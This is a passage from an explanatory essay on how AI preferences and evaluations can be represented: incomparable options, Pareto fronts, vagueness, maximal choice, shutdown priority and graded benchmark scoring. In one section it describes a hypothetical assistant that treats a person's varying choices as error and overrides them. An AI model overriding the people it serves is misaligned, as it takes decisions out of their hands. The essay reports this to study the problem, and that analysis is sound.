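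Groups can also produce preferences that no reward model fits, even if each member has a complete ranking. Suppose one annotator ranks the morning flight first, the evening flight second and asking third. Another ranks them evening, asking, morning, and a third ranks them asking, morning, evening. A two-to-one majority then prefers the morning flight to the evening flight, the evening flight to asking, and asking to the morning flight. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent majority preferences only if they contain no such cycle. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, forced seven language models to choose between pairs of options and found patterns in their choices that no single ordering with random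 errors could explain.

An obvious alternative is to keep a separate score for each objective and discard an option only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The remaining options form the Pareto front, where improving on one objective means doing worse on another. But Wang points out that the front doesn't identify incomparable options either. Three apples and four oranges would be on the front alongside one apple and seven oranges, whether the two bundles are equally good to someone or incomparable. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can also both be on it, even though the choice between them is easy.

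A set of reasonable weightings does better. Suppose that reasonable people give money a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 and give meaning the rest, and that one option counts as better only if it wins under every such weighting. With invented scores:

| Career | Money | Meaning | Total if money counts 0.4 | Total if money counts 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 5 | 2 | 3.20 | 3.80 |
| Law with a small bonus | 5.1 | 2 | 3.24 | 3.86 |
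| Philosophy | 2 | 5 | 3.80 | 3.20 |
| Law with a fortune | 12 | 2 | 6.00 | 8.00 |

In the table, law with a bonus beats plain law under every weighting, but neither beats philosophy under all of them, as in the small-improvement argument. Law with a fortune beats philosophy under every weighting, although both are on the Pareto front. Two options are equal only if their totals match under every weighting, so equality is distinct from incomparability.

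### Is the better option merely unknown, or is "better" vague?

One objection to the argument is that one career is better, or the two are exactly equal, and people can't tell. The replies that scored 0, 0.6 and 1.2 show how this could happen. Neither of the first two looks better than the other, and the third is noticeably better than the first but not than the second. These judgements match the first three steps of the argument, even though all three replies are on one scale.

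In *Hard Choices*, Chang suggests enlarging the improvement until it is clearly outside the chooser's margin of error. That isn't quite enough. If the smallest noticeable difference is 1 point, an improvement from 0 to 1.2 is noticeable but can still leave the improved option within 1 point of the other. The improvement has to be more than twice the smallest noticeable difference. If two options are within 1 point of each other and one improves by more than 2, it must end up more than 1 point ahead, so a chooser with a single scale would notice. Someone who still finds neither option better must have a reason other than failing to notice a small difference. This test assumes that people compare unlike things as finely as like things, which may be false for careers.

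Chang's other answer is that a person's own judgment sometimes settles the comparison. If coffee and tea taste very different to you, and you judge that neither tastes better, you can't have missed some further fact about which you like the taste of more. This is more persuasive for drinks than for careers. For cases like careers, Chang imagines a committee that has studied two philosophers' work in depth and concludes that neither shows more talent. The committee's research is positive evidence for "neither", rather than a lack of evidence either way. A sceptic can still answer that a careful committee may have reached the limit of what it can detect.

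The more influential reply, which Broome defends in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, is that "better" is vague in the way "bald" is. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't change that. On this account, a vague word has many possible precise meanings, and a statement is definitely true only if it is true under all of them. Some precise meanings of "better" favour law and others favour philosophy, so neither career is definitely better. An extra $1,000 changes the verdict under too few of these meanings to make either career definitely better.

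Broome illustrates the advantage of this view with Sartre's student, who must choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French Forces. As his chance of reaching Britain improves, the case for leaving gets gradually stronger. Vagueness explains this, because leaving becomes better under more and more of the precise meanings. If it were instead simply false, over some range of chances, that either option was better, the comparison would apparently stay the same throughout that range. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive, and concedes that a principle he once used to rule out true incomparability has counterexamples.

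*The small improvement argument*, a 2008 paper, also holds that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from this kind of vagueness. Chang objects that if it were merely indeterminate which career to choose, tossing a coin would always be reasonable, which seems wrong for a decision that shapes a life. Chang considers the careers comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal.

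A developer can often leave open whether two actions are incomparable, on a par or only vaguely ranked. One label can cover all three cases, because "better under every reasonable weighting" and "better under every precise meaning" are the same kind of rule. Ignorance about which action is better needs a different label, because more information could resolve it.

### Choosing when nothing is best

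An assistant may have to act even if its options have no complete ranking. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, points out that people often have to choose whether or not they have finished judging. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which is not worse than any other. If a career in philosophy and a career in law with a small bonus can't be ranked against each other, and no other available career is better than either, both are maximal but neither is optimal. A chooser who accepts a maximal option can pick either career instead of waiting, possibly forever, for an optimal one.

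The maximal options aren't necessarily the acceptable ones. Suppose the morning flight is better than the evening flight, and asking is incomparable with both. Then the maximal options are the morning flight and asking, although the evening flight is acceptable too. If only the refund and doing nothing were available, the better of the two would be maximal but still unacceptable. Whether an option is maximal depends on the alternatives, so a developer who wants the assistant to stop when nothing is good enough still needs a cut-off.

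Wang describes this approach in organ allocation, where researchers simulated hundreds of policies for sharing donated livers. The policies differed in total deaths, regional fairness and transport distance. The researchers identified those that couldn't be improved on one measure without getting worse on another, and left policymakers to choose among them.

A series of permissible choices between incomparable options can leave someone worse off. If neither law nor philosophy is the better career, with or without a bonus for the legal job, someone may swap the legal job with the bonus for philosophy, and later swap philosophy for the same legal job without the bonus. They could even pay to get the bonus back and then repeat the cycle. An agent can avoid this by remembering its earlier choices and never accepting an option worse than one it has given up. An agent that maximises a single fixed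 score doesn't need this safeguard, because it would never move to a lower score.

Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* lists other ways for an AI system to act when its objectives don't settle a choice: do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better action, or treat the options as equal. Eckersley thinks none is ideal but expects some to be workable, depending on the application. The airline assistant can ask a passenger who is torn between two flights, but a car about to hit an obstacle can't ask anyone, and doing nothing may be its worst option.

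### Does safe AI need incomplete preferences?

Preferences are incomplete when they leave some options incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues argue that AI safety requires systems that can represent incomplete preferences. They study a game in which an assistant proposes an action and then carries it out, does nothing, or defers to a person, who can allow the action or switch the assistant off. The assistant's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, which it has to learn from the person's choices.

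An assistant loses nothing by deferring to a person who always chooses what they prefer, but it does better by deciding for a person who makes random errors if it is certain what that person wants. Benavoli and colleagues show that forced choices can make a consistent person look like someone who makes errors.

Suppose someone cares about money and meaning but has no fixed exchange rate between them. When they are forced to choose, the weight they give money averages about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. According to the paper's formula, they would pick law with a small bonus over philosophy about 53% of the time, but they would choose consistently whenever one career was better on both counts. The assistant treats the variation in their choices as error. Using the average weight, it scores law with the bonus at 3.55 and philosophy at 3.50. Deferring to the person is worth about 3.53,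 so the assistant overrides them and chooses law, for a gain of about 0.02.

Letting people say that two options are incomparable removes these apparent errors. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, no other action is then better than deferring on every count. However, the same may be true of carrying out the proposed action, in which case the result doesn't settle what the assistant should do. Their assistant takes no action in undecided cases, but inaction isn't always safe.

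Forced choices also don't always lead to the original problem, because an assistant that learned a person's preferences from them may still defer if it is uncertain about those preferences. The proof therefore supports recording incomparability as one safeguard among others, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title.

For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues propose a strict order of priorities. The assistant first checks whether an action complies with the person's instruction to shut down or keep running, then ranks only the compliant actions by how well they serve its task. The first check works like a pass/fail cut-off, so no amount of success at the task can make up for ignoring a shutdown instruction.

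### When quality above the cut-off matters

A ranking can record useful differences between acceptable options. If a company runs a database query a million times a day, a version that takes a tenth of a second is worth much more than one that takes a second, even if both are fast enough to pass a test. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, November 2026) shows how pass/fail scoring hides such differences between the strongest AI agents.

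Agents can be grouped into tiers whose members a benchmark can't reliably distinguish. In September 2024, the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified had scores spanning 19.2 percentage points and formed three tiers. By September 2026, their scores were within 3.6 points of each other and they formed one tier, with no significant difference between any of the 45 pairs. The benchmark still had difficult problems for every agent, since it took all ten together to solve 91% of them.

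Errors in the tests made the order even less reliable. Stronger tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions. This rate varied between agents by about 2 points, more than the 0.2 to 0.4 points that typically separated neighbours in the ranking. Better tests and more tasks would make the order more reliable.

A second problem is that all passing results earn the same credit, however good they are. ALE-Bench scores programs in 40 optimisation contests, and its official scores separate the top ten models into three tiers. When Dong and colleagues instead counted a run as a pass if it matched the median human contestant, all ten fell into one tier, and five models passed 39 of the 40 contests. Nearly half of all runs beat the median human, but pass-or-fail scoring didn't record by how much.

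Raising the cut-off moved the problem to other models. The researchers compared 46 models released by the end of 2025 with 95 released later:

| Scoring rule | Tiers in earlier top ten | Tiers in later top ten | Earlier models with zero on every contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Pass at the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Pass at a level chosen to separate earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
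| Graded score | 2 | 3 | 0% |

The graded score uses a baseline result and a strong reference result. For a valid solution with result *J*, it is

log(*J* / baseline) / log(reference / baseline)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. Suppose the baseline program runs at normal speed and the reference runs twice as fast. A program that is 1.4 times as fast scores about 0.5, one that is twice as fast scores 1, and one that is four times as fast scores 2. Anything eight or more times as fast scores 3, so one extraordinary result can't dominate the average. An invalid solution scores 0 however fast it is.

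Dong and colleagues also reran 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, and recorded the quantities that the tests normally measure and discard. Pass/fail scores couldn't separate Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On one task that all three always passed, Opus 5's median solution was 10.9 times as fast as the starting program, while the other two models' solutions were 1.3 times as fast. Across all 13 tasks, graded scores separated four of the six pairs among the four models tested, only one more than pass/fail scores did.

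Grading doesn't always help. On MLE-bench, which uses data-science competitions, pass/fail scores separated the top ten into four tiers and the graded score into only three. Many tasks have no natural quantity to grade. Only 18 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and the researchers found none that do in their samples from SWE-bench Verified and τ²-Bench. For example, an airline booking can be right or wrong, but there is no obvious way to measure how much better one correct booking is than another.

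A tie between agents can also be all that a buyer needs to know. Four of the top agents that tied on Terminal-Bench 2.0 have list prices, and their median cost per run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. A company that needs only a passing solution can choose the cheapest. Dong and colleagues recommend reporting the pass rate first, then the quality of valid results, with cost listed separately. Training on the quality score would bring back the risk of over-optimisation. A capped reward may reduce that risk but doesn't remove it.

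### Who sets the cut-off?

Setting the pass mark at the median human leads to different conclusions about the same runs than setting it at the contest winner, and the data can't show which mark is right. Someone has to decide what counts as good enough, and that decision can favour some people over others. An airline might accept any flight on the same day, while a parent with small children might reject one that leaves at dawn. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argues that designing any system involves political choices about whose values count, including those of people the system affects only indirectly.

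A ranking also requires such choices. To rank a car's possible paths, engineers combine safety, comfort, progress and other objectives into one number. They set the weights using test scenarios, and Wang notes that nobody claims these weights are a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk. Outsiders can at least see and dispute a cut-off easily, but they may never notice a weight inside a reward function.

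The cut-off may also be vague. Broome discusses an example from Luke Elson, who prefers to take holidays in large countries but doesn't care how large. China is definitely large enough, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. Elson's preference defines a set of acceptable countries, with no ranking inside or outside the set. Labelling France either acceptable or unacceptable would make the set more precise than his preference is.

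A developer can handle this vagueness by using a range of cut-offs. The airline actions had scores of 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. If reasonable cut-offs run from 0.4 to 0.6, the same three actions pass at every cut-off. If they run from 0.6 to 0.8, the evening flight is borderline, but the assistant can still book the morning flight or ask, provided the airline's rules allow it. The developer has to settle the borderline case only when no clearly acceptable action is available.

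### What each format records

A partial order ranks some pairs of options and marks others as incomparable. In the table, a partial order is assumed to have a separate label for equally good options. An acceptable set also leaves options unranked, but it doesn't show whether they are equal, incomparable or not compared.

| Target format | Best option | Cut-off | Degrees of quality | Incomparability |
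|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-winner target | Yes | No | No | No |
| Full ranking | Yes | No | Order only | No |
| Acceptable set | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ordinal bands | Only the best band | Yes, if a boundary marks it | A few levels | No |
| Score | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Score with a cut-off | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Partial order | Only if one exists | No | Order only, for comparable options | Yes |
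| Partial order with an acceptable set | Only if one exists | Yes | Order only, for comparable options | Yes |
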